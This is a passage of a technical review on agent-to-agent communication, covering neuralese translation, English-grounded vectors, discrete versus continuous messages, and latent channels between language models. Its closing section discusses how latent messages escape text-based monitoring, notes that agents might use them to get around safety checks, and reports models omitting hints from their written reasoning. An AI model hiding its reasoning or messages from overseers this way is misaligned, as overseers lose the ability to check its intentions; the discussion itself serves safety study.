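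Clustering is easy because it needs only recorded messages and the inputs behind them. But the researcher has to guess which properties of the inputs to use as labels. Most systems also use vectors much longer than two numbers, and researchers often use a method called t-SNE to reduce these to a two-dimensional map. These maps keep close neighbours together but distort larger distances, and can show groups that don't exist in the original vectors. Passing cluster averages to the receiver, as Lan and colleagues did, is a good safeguard.

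### Translating vectors by matching beliefs

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) wanted to label the vector messages that networks develop, which they call "neuralese", with phrases that people use. Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but nobody speaks both English and neuralese to produce such pairs. Pairing the messages that people and agents send in the same situation is also unreliable, because they may choose to communicate different things.

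Their solution defines the meaning of a message as the belief it gives a listener about the sender's situation. Let *x*ₐ be what the sender sees, *x*_b what the listener sees, and *z* the message. By Bayes' rule, a listener who knows how the sender behaves should believe

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'} p(z \mid x')\, p(x', x_b)}$$

This works for a phrase as well as for a vector. The mismatch between a vector *z* and a phrase *z*′ is then the average difference between the two beliefs:

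$$q(z, z') = E\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\ \|\ \beta(z', x_b)\big)\big], \qquad D_{KL}(\beta \| \beta') = \sum_{x_a} \beta(x_a) \log \frac{\beta(x_a)}{\beta'(x_a)}$$

*D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the beliefs are identical. The average gives most weight to situations in which both messages are likely. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the smallest *q*.

Suppose a car can be before, in or past an intersection, and a listener who receives a vector gives these positions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the phrase "in the intersection" produces probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the divergence between the two sets of beliefs is 0.04. If people say "yes" equally often in all three positions, hearing it leaves the listener with one third for each, and the divergence is 0.46. "In the intersection" is therefore the better translation, even if drivers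 in the intersection say "yes" more often. In that case, a method that picks the most likely phrase for the situation would choose "yes".

Andreas and colleagues considered defining meaning by the listener's actions instead, but rejected the idea with an example. One language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other can only distinguish "few" sides from "many". The listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator that maximises success would therefore choose "few" and mislead anyone trying to understand the message.

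Accurate beliefs still put a limit on how much reward a translation can cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most *D*, a known inequality limits the gap between the two beliefs to √(*D*/2). A listener with the translated belief can therefore misjudge the value of any action by at most that much. It may overrate the action it takes and underrate the best one, so it loses at most twice the gap:

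$$2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$$

The guarantee is loose and covers only simplified games with one message and one action. Even for the good match in the example, with a divergence of 0.04, it allows a loss of up to 0.3. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a divergence below 0.005.

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on messages that were vectors of 64 numbers, using three games. In one, a speaker had to identify one of two colours, and in another, one of two bird photographs. In the third, two drivers who couldn't see each other had to cross a road layout without colliding. The researchers measured how often a listener given the translated message could tell which of two situations the speaker had been in, so guessing would score 50%.

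| Game | Translation | Random message | Likeliest message | Matching beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Vector to English | 50% | 72% | 86% |
| Colours | English to vector | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Birds | Vector to English | 50% | 57% | 75% |
| Birds | English to vector | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Driving | Vector to English | 50% | 45% | 57% |
| Driving | English to vector | 50% | 45% | 61% |

Belief matching did best every time. With colours, translated vectors helped an English-speaking listener slightly more than human descriptions did (86% against 83%), which suggests that the agents had found a better way to tell colours apart. The five best translations of one colour vector were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple". For another, they were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown".

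The driving results are much weaker. Agents using their own vectors scored 85% on that test and people using English 77%, so translation lost most of the information. Andreas and colleagues also tested trained agents alongside recordings of human players, translating the human messages into vectors. The agents completed 67% of games with belief matching and 64% with random translations, so the task hardly depended on the translation.

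The English-speaking listener in all these tests was a statistical model. Its judgements matched people's 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games, so the scores only estimate how well people would understand the translations.

The method needs examples of people playing the same game. For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues collected 382 games at 25 cents per player, about $190 in total. People could send one to three words at a time, and the translator could choose only from messages that occurred more than three times. For birds, it chose from 50 two-word phrases.

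A short list of phrases is also the main reason the method can mislead. It always returns the closest phrase, even when none is close to the vector's meaning. If a vector gave a car's exact coordinates and the list had only "going north" and "I'm done", the method would translate it as one of those. The value of *q* gives some warning, so a careful reader would check it along with the phrase.

The criterion also does not account for what the receiver does. In Lowe and colleagues' experiment, messages carried information about the sender even though the receiver never got a real message. Belief matching could translate those messages into sensible English, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the agents were communicating.

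The translator treats each vector as a whole. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) builds on the translator to look for compositional structure in the vectors, pairing them with English expressions that pick out the same objects.

### Training vectors to lie near English sentences

A designer can also make the vectors easier to read from the start. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, did this with a method called LangGround:

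1. Agents run by GPT-4 play the task through a text interface and send each other messages in English. The researchers record each message with what the agent saw and did.
2. A language model converts every recorded message into an embedding *h* of 256 numbers.
3. The agents under training send vectors *c* of the same length. When an agent's situation and action match a recorded case, an extra loss pulls its vector towards the embedding of the recorded message.
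4. To read a vector, the program looks up the recorded sentence whose embedding is most similar.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum \big[1 - \cos(c, h)\big]$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If λ is too large, the agents can't learn the task properly, and if it is too small, their vectors don't move towards the English ones.

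Li and colleagues used a search game, in which three predators look for one stationary prey on a 5 × 5 grid, and a rescue game, in which three specialists defuse bombs in five rooms. The recordings supplied between 1,893 and 2,550 messages per task. Averaged over three runs, LangGround agents did about as well as the best earlier methods in the search game and learned to finish the rescue game in fewer steps. Part of that gain may not come from communication, because the reference message depends on the action as well as the observation, so the extra loss also gives the agents hints about what GPT-4 would do.

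To test whether the agents could describe new situations, Li and colleagues removed four prey locations from training. The cosine between the agents' vectors and the right English messages was still about 0.8 for all four. But a high cosine doesn't guarantee that the translation gives the coordinate a teammate needs, because embeddings of sentences that differ only in a coordinate are very similar. The cosine was 0.81 for prey at both (1, 3) and (1, 1), but the example translation names the correct cell only for (1, 3). For (1, 1), it reads "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture".

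Readability also depended on how many situations the recordings covered. On a larger 10 × 10 grid, the researchers supplied reference messages for only some of the situations and tested the agents in the others.

| Situations with reference messages | Cosine with the right English message |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.775 |
| 75% | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.304 |
| 25% | 0.188 |

When the recordings covered half the situations, the vectors for the rest bore little relation to the English ones. This is a serious limit for larger tasks, where recordings can cover only a small fraction of the possible situations.

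Li and colleagues tested teams of two trained agents and one GPT-4 agent, with no human participants, and translated the messages in both directions. The table gives the average number of steps to finish over 24 rounds, so lower is better. The agents in the second row send vectors from which a network can reconstruct what they saw, but the vectors are not linked to English.

| Trained agents | Search, sees neighbouring cells | Search, sees own cell only | Rescue |
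|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Vectors not tied to English | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No communication | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround clearly beat no communication in the last two columns. Only the comparison with untied vectors tests whether the English helped, and it is inconclusive. LangGround did better than untied vectors in both search games and worse in the rescue game, but none of the three differences exceeds about one and a half standard errors.

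A LangGround vector can also carry information that the translation leaves out. The cosine ignores a vector's length, so a sender could use short and long vectors with the same direction as different messages, and both would get the same translation. The direction can also carry extra information, because it doesn't have to match the English embedding exactly. At a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the embedding. Nobody has shown that LangGround agents send extra information in either way, but the loss doesn't prevent it. A researcher could check by replacing each vector with the embedding of its translation and measuring how much the team's performance falls.

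### Replacing the vectors with words

Later work used actual words instead of vectors near English. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe what they saw in a tiny language with words such as "Prey" and "North". A hand-written program supplied the correct descriptions during training. The researchers compared these agents with their own version of LangGround and with agents that sent ordinary learned vectors, on five tasks with seven runs each.

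The agents that used words did best on all five tasks, and their messages averaged only 1.19 words. The LangGround version was usually the best of the vector methods. But in a game where two agents had to find and occupy landmarks of the same colour, it did about as badly as agents that didn't communicate, while ordinary vectors did almost as well as words.

Messages tied to English should also help agents work with partners from other training runs, since they all learn from the same sentences. Toquebiau and colleagues mixed agents from different runs and found that LangGround agents lost about as much performance as agents using ordinary vectors. Agents that used words lost only a moderate amount and stayed ahead in every mix.

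They also measured how cleanly the internal vectors behind the messages separated by description. On the silhouette score, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, the agents with words scored 0.59 and the LangGround version 0.06. The comparison puts LangGround at a disadvantage, though, because its vectors had only 4 numbers here, compared with 16 for the other agents and 256 in the original work.

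The agents with words had correct descriptions to learn from and a separate network for interpreting them, so their advantage isn't evidence that discrete messages are better in general. Part of that advantage came from better internal representations, since learning to describe the world also helped agents that never communicated.

The drawback of this approach is that someone has to decide in advance what is worth mentioning, and the agents can't report anything the language has no word for. But a person can talk to them directly. When the researchers inserted messages that prey was in a particular direction, the agents generally moved that way more often, though the effect was less clear for "West" because these agents already tended to go left.

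Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, combine the two ideas. Their agents learn their own compressed discrete symbols, and data from a language model ties the symbols to human concepts. The researchers report better task performance, efficiency and interpretability than earlier methods.

### Discrete and continuous messages on the same collision videos

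None of these studies isolates the effect of discreteness. Kaszyński's experiment with colliding balls, described earlier, comes closest. Blanking out a block of the message gave a selectivity of 0.807 for discrete messages and 0.722 for continuous ones, and five of the 20 continuous runs collapsed.

Each of the four senders produced two symbols with five options each in the discrete version, and two sets of five numbers between −1 and 1 in the continuous version. Both versions used the same video features, receivers and training settings. The discrete agents were correct on 87.4% of new combinations of mass ratio and elasticity. Kaszyński describes the continuous agents' accuracy as comparable but gives no figure.

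The difference in selectivity is statistically significant at the 5% level, but each block that Kaszyński set to zero contained ten numbers, which is one sender's entire message. The score therefore measures how the senders divided the work. It doesn't test whether the two symbols within a message had separate meanings, although Kaszyński presents it as evidence that discreteness aligns positions with properties.

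Setting a block to zero also affects the two kinds of message differently. A discrete sender never transmits five zeros, because a one-hot vector always contains a 1, so the receiver gets an input unlike any it was trained on. For a continuous sender, zero is the middle of the normal range. This difference could explain some of the gap. A fairer test would swap in the same sender's message about another video, as Chaabouni and colleagues did when they shuffled symbols between messages.

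The collapsed runs could also affect the comparison, because Kaszyński doesn't say whether the continuous average includes them. If it does, and those five runs averaged about 0.47, the other 15 would have averaged 0.807, the same as the discrete runs. The difference would then reflect how often training fails rather than how well organised the vectors are when it succeeds.

If both versions were equally prone to collapse, all five collapses would occur in the same version about 5% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but only just. As noted earlier, the continuous agents also used settings chosen for discrete ones.

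How the message was divided among senders seems to have mattered more than the kind of message. Using simpler videos of a ball on a ramp and only discrete symbols, Kaszyński counted how many runs developed messages in which each position mainly stood for one property. This happened in 43 of 80 runs with two senders and in all 80 with four. It happened in only 7 of 20 runs with two senders and longer messages, which Kaszyński takes as proof that the number of senders matters and capacity doesn't. But the longer messages allowed only 625 different messages per video, compared with about 390,000 for four senders, so capacity may still explain part of the difference.

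Both versions of the collision experiment had four senders and separate outputs, so continuous messages got most of this built-in structure too. That may be why their selectivity was nearly as high. The experiment didn't test a single sender with one long vector, which would be a harder case.

Kaszyński's most convincing evidence that discrete messages can be readable comes from an experiment that was not run with continuous messages. A sender that had learned to describe the ramp videos was kept fixed while a new receiver learned to answer a new question, whether one ball's elasticity was greater than another ball's friction. The receiver answered correctly for 93.8% of new combinations. Symbols were then blanked out individually. Blanking out the two it needed lowered accuracy by 14.7 and 15.2 percentage points, while blanking out the two it didn't need lowered it by 0.4 and 2.9. Because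 each symbol was tested separately, the results show that individual positions had separate uses. A natural next step would be to run the same test with vectors.

### How little direct evidence there is

Many experiments compare how well agents perform with discrete and continuous messages, but very few compare how readable the messages are while keeping other things equal. Kaszyński's experiment appears to be the only recent one that gives both kinds of message the same number of dimensions and tests how they are organised by intervening on the receiver's input. It uses one set of simulated videos.

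Two other studies partly compare discrete and continuous messages. In their 2021 work on message formats, described earlier, Li, Zhou and colleagues used probes to predict actions from both kinds. This measures how much a network can extract from a message, not whether a person could understand it.

The LangGround experiments measured topographic similarity, which was 0.54 for ordinary vectors and 0.35 for tokens from a learned list of 58. The token score had a spread of ±0.35, so the comparison is close to useless. It also shares the problem of unequal capacity, because a vector of 256 numbers can carry far more information than a single token from a list of 58, which carries at most 5.9 bits.

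Capacity is the easiest of these problems to fix. Kaszyński's discrete messages could carry 18.6 bits. The formula for a noisy channel gives a vector of 40 numbers the same limit when the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.9, so that the noise has slightly more variance than the numbers. An experiment could add that much noise, choose the training settings separately for each kind of message, and ask people to predict what the receiver will do from messages they haven't seen before. Tucker and colleagues' test with tokens on a map came close to this, but its participants never saw messages from a continuous sender.

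## Messages between language models: text or internal states

The agents described so far usually had to invent their code from nothing. Language models trained on human text already share a discrete code, and in most systems that combine several models, they write to each other in it. Since 2023, researchers have also passed internal numerical states from one model to another, which is called latent communication. In *Beyond Tokens*, Liu (2026) compared 18 representative studies of this method available by July 2026.

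### What a language model can send

The internal states come from the steps by which a model writes text:

1. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, its embedding.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token's vector into a new one, called a hidden state.
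3. Inside each layer, a token gathers information from the tokens before it, a process called attention. The layer computes a key and a value for every token, both of them vectors. It compares the current token with the earlier keys and adds up the earlier values, weighted by how well their keys match. The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache.
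4. The model converts the last token's final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws one. That token becomes the next input.

A text message consists of the tokens drawn in step 4. These tokens are discrete, like the symbols of earlier agents, but people can already read them. The alternatives to text are all continuous.

| What the sender transmits | Where it enters the receiver |
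|---|---|
| Text | At the first layer, as ordinary tokens |
| Averaged embeddings | At the first layer, in place of token embeddings |
| Hidden states | Between two layers, or at the first layer after some adjustment |
| Key-value cache | In the attention step of every layer, or of one chosen layer |

### Averaged embeddings

A method called CIPHER, from Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, removes the random draw in step 4. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, and that token has the embedding *e*ᵢ, the sender transmits

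$$\bar{e} = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

This is the same average that a receiver gets from a relaxed Gumbel-softmax symbol, but without the noise. Suppose a model doing a sum gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "6", the right digit, a probability of 0.4. A text message would usually contain only the "9". The average also shows the receiver that "6" was a likely alternative. The sender also uses the average as its own next input, and continues until it has a whole sequence of these vectors.

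Pham and colleagues tested CIPHER in debates where two copies of a model answered a question separately, then revised their answers twice after receiving each other's. The table gives accuracy for LLaMA2-70B, a large open model of the time.

| Task | Single answer | Text debate | CIPHER debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths (GSM8K) | 60.0% | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| High-school maths | 38.3% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
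| Professional psychology | 73.6% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Formal logic | 46.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Arithmetic | 79.5% | 81.1% | 85.0% |

The gains over text are small. The primary-school test had 200 questions, so a gain of 1.2 points is only two or three questions. But CIPHER also outperformed text on all five tasks with an older model, LLaMA-65B, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

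In a further test, the models kept nearly all of the gain when they used averages only where they were uncertain about the next token, but accuracy fell sharply when they used averages only where they were confident. This suggests that averages help by carrying information about alternative tokens that the model nearly output.

CIPHER doesn't save much time, since the sender still produces one vector for every token it would have written. The models also need the same tokenizer, so that their probabilities refer to the same vocabulary.

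### Hidden states

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, sent a single vector:

1. The sender processes its own prompt up to layer 26, and the program copies the hidden state of the last token.
2. The receiver processes a different prompt, also up to layer 26. The program replaces the hidden state of its last token with the copy.
3. The receiver continues through its remaining layers and writes an answer as usual.

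One test was a small signalling game in which the sender's prompt might be "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver had to name the country Alice was in. In another game, the sender read a tip sheet about three companies and the receiver had to choose which one to invest in. Both agents were copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| What the receiver gets | Countries | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 54.3% |
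| A text message | 77% | 85.7% |
| One hidden state | 83% | 95.7% |
| The sender's whole prompt | 86% | 100% |

One vector was evidently enough to convey a simple fact. The lead over text is less certain, because the tests had only 100 questions about countries and 70 about investments. Ramesh and Li also chose layer 26 after trying 900 pairs of layers on the same games, which favours their method.

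They then paired LLaMA-3.2-3B with LLaMA-3.1-8B on seven sets of 100 questions. Sending a hidden state beat a text debate on five sets, tied on one and lost on GSM8K, by 64% to 75%. It used less than a quarter of the computation that the debate did. The largest reported gain was in formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%, a relative increase of 27%.

The loss on GSM8K makes sense, because a model that writes out its working can build on each step, and a single vector from the prompt contains no working. Some of the gains may have little to do with communication. The smaller model alone scored 0% on multiple-choice law questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to answer in the required form. Differences in score between methods could then partly reflect how often each method produces a valid answer, as well as what information the models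 exchange.

The sender can also transmit more hidden states. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a method in which the sender writes a plan and the program collects the final hidden state for every token. A small trained network adapts these vectors, and the receiver takes them as input as if they were embeddings.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a 7-billion-parameter receiver completed 70.5% of familiar tasks with Interlat, compared with 67.1% for the best version trained on written plans. On new tasks the two were nearly equal, at 65.4% and 64.9%. On a set of maths problems, written plans did better (38.4% to 36.9%), although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest ones.

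### Combining two models' caches

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had one model help another with a question that both had read. At each layer *n*, the receiver's cache *C*ₙ changes to

$$C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\ S_{g(n)}\big)$$

where *S* is the sender's cache, *g*(*n*) is the matching layer in the sender, and *F*ₙ is a trained network called a fuser. The program matches the two models' last layers first and works backwards. If their tokenizers differ, it pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's token that covers most of the same characters. A gate at each layer switches the addition on or off, and its training uses a binary form of the Gumbel-softmax, so this continuous channel contains a few discrete choices of its own.

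Backpropagation trains only the fusers, while both language models stay frozen. The main version was trained on 500,000 general examples. The next table shows average accuracy over four multiple-choice benchmarks, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender. In the text version, the sender wrote a short analysis that the receiver read along with the question.

| Setting | Average accuracy |
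|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after extra training | 41.5% |
| Text from the other model | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache from the other model | 48.0% |

Sending caches scored more than five points higher than sending text. But a sender identical to the receiver, which adds no new information, already produced 9.5 of the 11 points gained over the receiver alone. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the fusers, which had 478 million trainable parameters, compared with 596 million in the receiver. The text version had no training. A fairer comparison would also train the receiver to use the sender's text.

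The speed gain is easier to attribute to the channel. On one benchmark, answering a question took 1.6 seconds with text and 0.45 seconds with caches. Generating the sender's 80 tokens one at a time took 1.3 of the 1.6 seconds, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

### Passing on every layer, or only one

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a method that needs no training. In its basic form, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Each of the other three multiplies its final hidden state by a fixed matrix, which makes it resemble an input embedding, and feeds the result back in as its next input. It repeats this up to 80 times. The program then passes the key-value cache from all layers to the next copy, which can attend to it as if it had processed the earlier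 material itself.

Zou and colleagues found that, across nine benchmarks, this chain was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same four agents exchanging text, and about four times as fast. Later work such as *SkillMem* (2026) uses the chain as a base system.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, showed that the agents can pass on the keys and values of just one layer. Their method, KITE, first finds a suitable layer for each model. The solver answers 350 sample questions with the full cache, and the program records its final hidden states. It then repeats the run with the cache of one layer at a time, forcing the solver to produce the same tokens. For each layer *l*, the program computes the average squared change in the hidden states:

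$$D_l = \frac{1}{Td} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_t^{\text{full}} - h_t^{(l)} \big\rVert^2$$

*T* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of a hidden state. The agents transmit only the layer with the smallest *D*, averaged over the sample questions. The silent agents also start each further step of reasoning at that layer, which saves the computation in the layers below.

This reduced message volume 28-fold for a model with 28 layers and 36-fold for models with 36 layers. The table gives accuracy and seconds per question for Qwen3-8B on four of the seven tasks.

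| Task | Text | All layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 95.1% (27 s) | 93.7% (7 s) | 94.2% (7 s) |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 89.6% (111 s) | 80.5% (63 s) | 88.4% (57 s) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.0% (246 s) | 46.4% (88 s) | 49.4% (115 s) |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 76.6% (542 s) | 46.6% (423 s) | 63.3% (601 s) |

Using one layer generally worked better than using all of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other layers pass on redundant or conflicting information. But their main comparison doesn't include a solver working alone, and the solver always sees the question. A single layer might do better partly because it disturbs the solver less.

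Their results for the full cache also contradict the earlier ones. Over 21 combinations of model and task, LatentMAS did worse than text in 18, tied in two and did better in one. Much of the disagreement is about how well the text agents do. On the programming task with Qwen3-8B, both groups measured 80.5% for LatentMAS, but text scored 80.5% in Zou and colleagues' experiment and 89.6% in the later one. The later experiment allowed outputs of 8,192 tokens on that task instead of 4,096, and a tighter limit is more likely to cut off agents that reason in writing. The limit can't explain the whole difference, though, because both groups used the same one for competition maths, where their results differ even more.

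KITE beat text in 10 of the 21 combinations and lost in the other 11. Six of those wins were with the smallest model. With the largest model, text was more accurate on six of the seven tasks, so speed is currently a stronger reason than accuracy to use caches.

### Fifteen bits against forty thousand

Papers on latent communication often argue that a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,000. Liu repeats these figures, as do Du and colleagues. The 15 bits are the logarithm of the vocabulary size, as in the capacity formulas earlier. The size of a hidden state depends on the model and on the precision of its numbers. Liu describes a vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, which would be 131,072 bits. The figure of 40,000 would fit a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, which comes to 40,960 bits.

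The comparison is between one token and one vector, but a text message has many tokens. About 2,700 tokens have the same nominal capacity as a 40,000-bit vector, and agents that reason in writing often produce more tokens than that.

It also treats every stored bit as usable. Zou and colleagues make a more modest assumption in their theoretical analysis, where a hidden state is a sum of *d* basic directions, each with a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. That allows 3ᵈ states, or about 1.58*d* bits. For *d* = 2,560 this is about 4,060 bits, equivalent to 236 tokens. Even then, the sender must be able to produce every combination and the receiver must be able to tell them all apart, which nobody has shown.

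Experiments suggest that receivers use much less information than the messages can hold. Interlat's full messages had roughly 440 vectors. Du and colleagues trained a sender to compress them to eight, which cut the time to produce a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. With eight vectors, the 7-billion-parameter receiver kept about half of its gain from communication on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the receiver did slightly worse than with no message.

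The researchers also replaced whole messages with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. On new tasks, the same receiver succeeded 64.9% of the time with these vectors and 65.4% with real messages, so its success can hardly have depended on the messages' detailed content. Two other models did depend on it, as their success rates fell by 6 and 23 points in the same test.

A more basic limit is that a model computes the hidden states for a prompt without any randomness, so they can't contain more information than the prompt and the model's weights. In LatentMAS, the solver has the same weights and receives the same question as the other agents, so it could in principle compute everything they send. The messages mainly save computation, and they can save a lot of it even when they contain very little new information.

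The cache for a piece of text can also contain information from the text before it. Fu and colleagues placed worked examples before a question, computed the cache, and then deleted the examples' part. Using only the question's part, the model scored 62.3%, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept the examples' part. The question's keys and values therefore retained most of the examples' benefit.

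This could help explain a result in Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), *Agent Primitives*. They gave a model partial solutions to maths problems, mixed with sentences from unrelated problems. With 25 such sentences, accuracy was 40% when the model received text and 77% when it received a cache. They justify sending caches on the grounds that a receiver should behave much the same with a cache as with the text it was computed from, so a gap this large is surprising. The sender may have processed the noisy text in a more helpful context, or the two versions may have differed in some other way.

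Claims about bandwidth also depend on the bits per number. Zhang and colleagues count each token of text as a full embedding, which makes text look larger than one layer of cache. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-8B, they count 7.6 million numbers for text and 3.0 million for the cache layer. In practice a system would transmit each token's position in the vocabulary, which takes about 17 bits. The text then takes about 32,000 bits, while the cache layer, at 16 bits per number, takes 48 million, about 1,500 times as many. This difference matters little when all the agents run on one machine, but it would matter over a slow network.

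### Training and compatibility

CIPHER, LatentMAS, KITE and the basic method of Ramesh and Li work without training. They rely on the receiver's ability to use vectors it was not trained on, so CIPHER and LatentMAS keep their inputs close to ordinary embeddings.

When Du and colleagues taught the sender in Interlat to compress its messages, they froze the receiver and passed the gradient of the receiver's loss back through the vectors. This is a long-known advantage of continuous messages, and it applies here to pretrained models. Training with text messages would require REINFORCE or another estimator. But the receiver also had to learn to read the vectors. Without the adapting network, it completed only about 4% of tasks.

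Compatibility is a bigger obstacle for internal states than for text. Jin and colleagues use the same model for every agent, because one model's keys and values would have a different meaning in another model. Even between identical models, the program has to renumber the positions in a transferred cache, since the keys encode each token's position. Fu and colleagues' fusers can connect different models, but a fuser must be trained for each pair.

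Hidden states may transfer more easily. Ramesh and Li moved them between model families without a learned translation, and this worked better than having the models debate in text in most cases. All these methods, though, require access to the models' internals, which companies that sell only text output don't provide.

### Text as a record, and how to read the alternatives

Text between agents leaves a record that a person or another model can check for mistakes or signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues for keeping models' reasoning in text. On hard enough tasks, it argues, today's models need written reasoning as working memory, so some of what matters has to appear there. A model that reasons in vectors does not need this written memory. The paper calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile and recommends that developers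 consider how their design choices affect it. Its argument is about a single model's reasoning, but it applies at least as well to messages between models.

A model's written account of its reasoning isn't always accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A fluent message between agents could leave out its real basis in the same way. Even so, an investigator can compare a text message with what the sender later does, whereas a list of vectors contains no readable statement to compare.

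Reading the vectors requires extra tools, and each gives an incomplete reading. Pham and colleagues translate CIPHER messages by finding the nearest token to each vector. In the example with the two digits, that would probably give "9" and omit the "6", which is the information that CIPHER adds. Du and colleagues plotted Interlat messages and found that those from different tasks formed separate groups. They acknowledge that the messages are not directly readable and that agents might use them to get around safety measures that check language.

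*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always give different hidden states, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from those states. An auditor could use this algorithm to find out what text a sender had received, but not what the sender had inferred from it. The algorithm also doesn't apply directly to the silent steps in LatentMAS, because their inputs are vectors that don't correspond to any original text.

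Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" for those steps. While an agent produces its vectors, the same model also writes a text response from the same context, but only the vectors go to the next agent. In 100 maths problems, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong.

They conclude that the text is a reliable probe, but it is a second attempt at the problem, not a translation of the vectors. Both attempts would tend to fail on the same hard questions. In one of their examples, a doll in a maths problem costs as much as three action figures, and the price of a red car follows with no comma in between. The refiner added the price of a car to the price of the doll in its text, and the solver made the same mistake in its answer. Any copy of the model might have misread that sentence, whatever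 was in the vectors. A stronger test would swap in the vectors from another problem and check whether the debugging text changes along with the solver's answer.

Ramesh and Li suggest translating hidden states based on the beliefs those states produce in a listener, as Andreas and colleagues did with the vectors of small agents. This would at least tie the translation to what a receiver can learn from the message, but Ramesh and Li leave it for future work.
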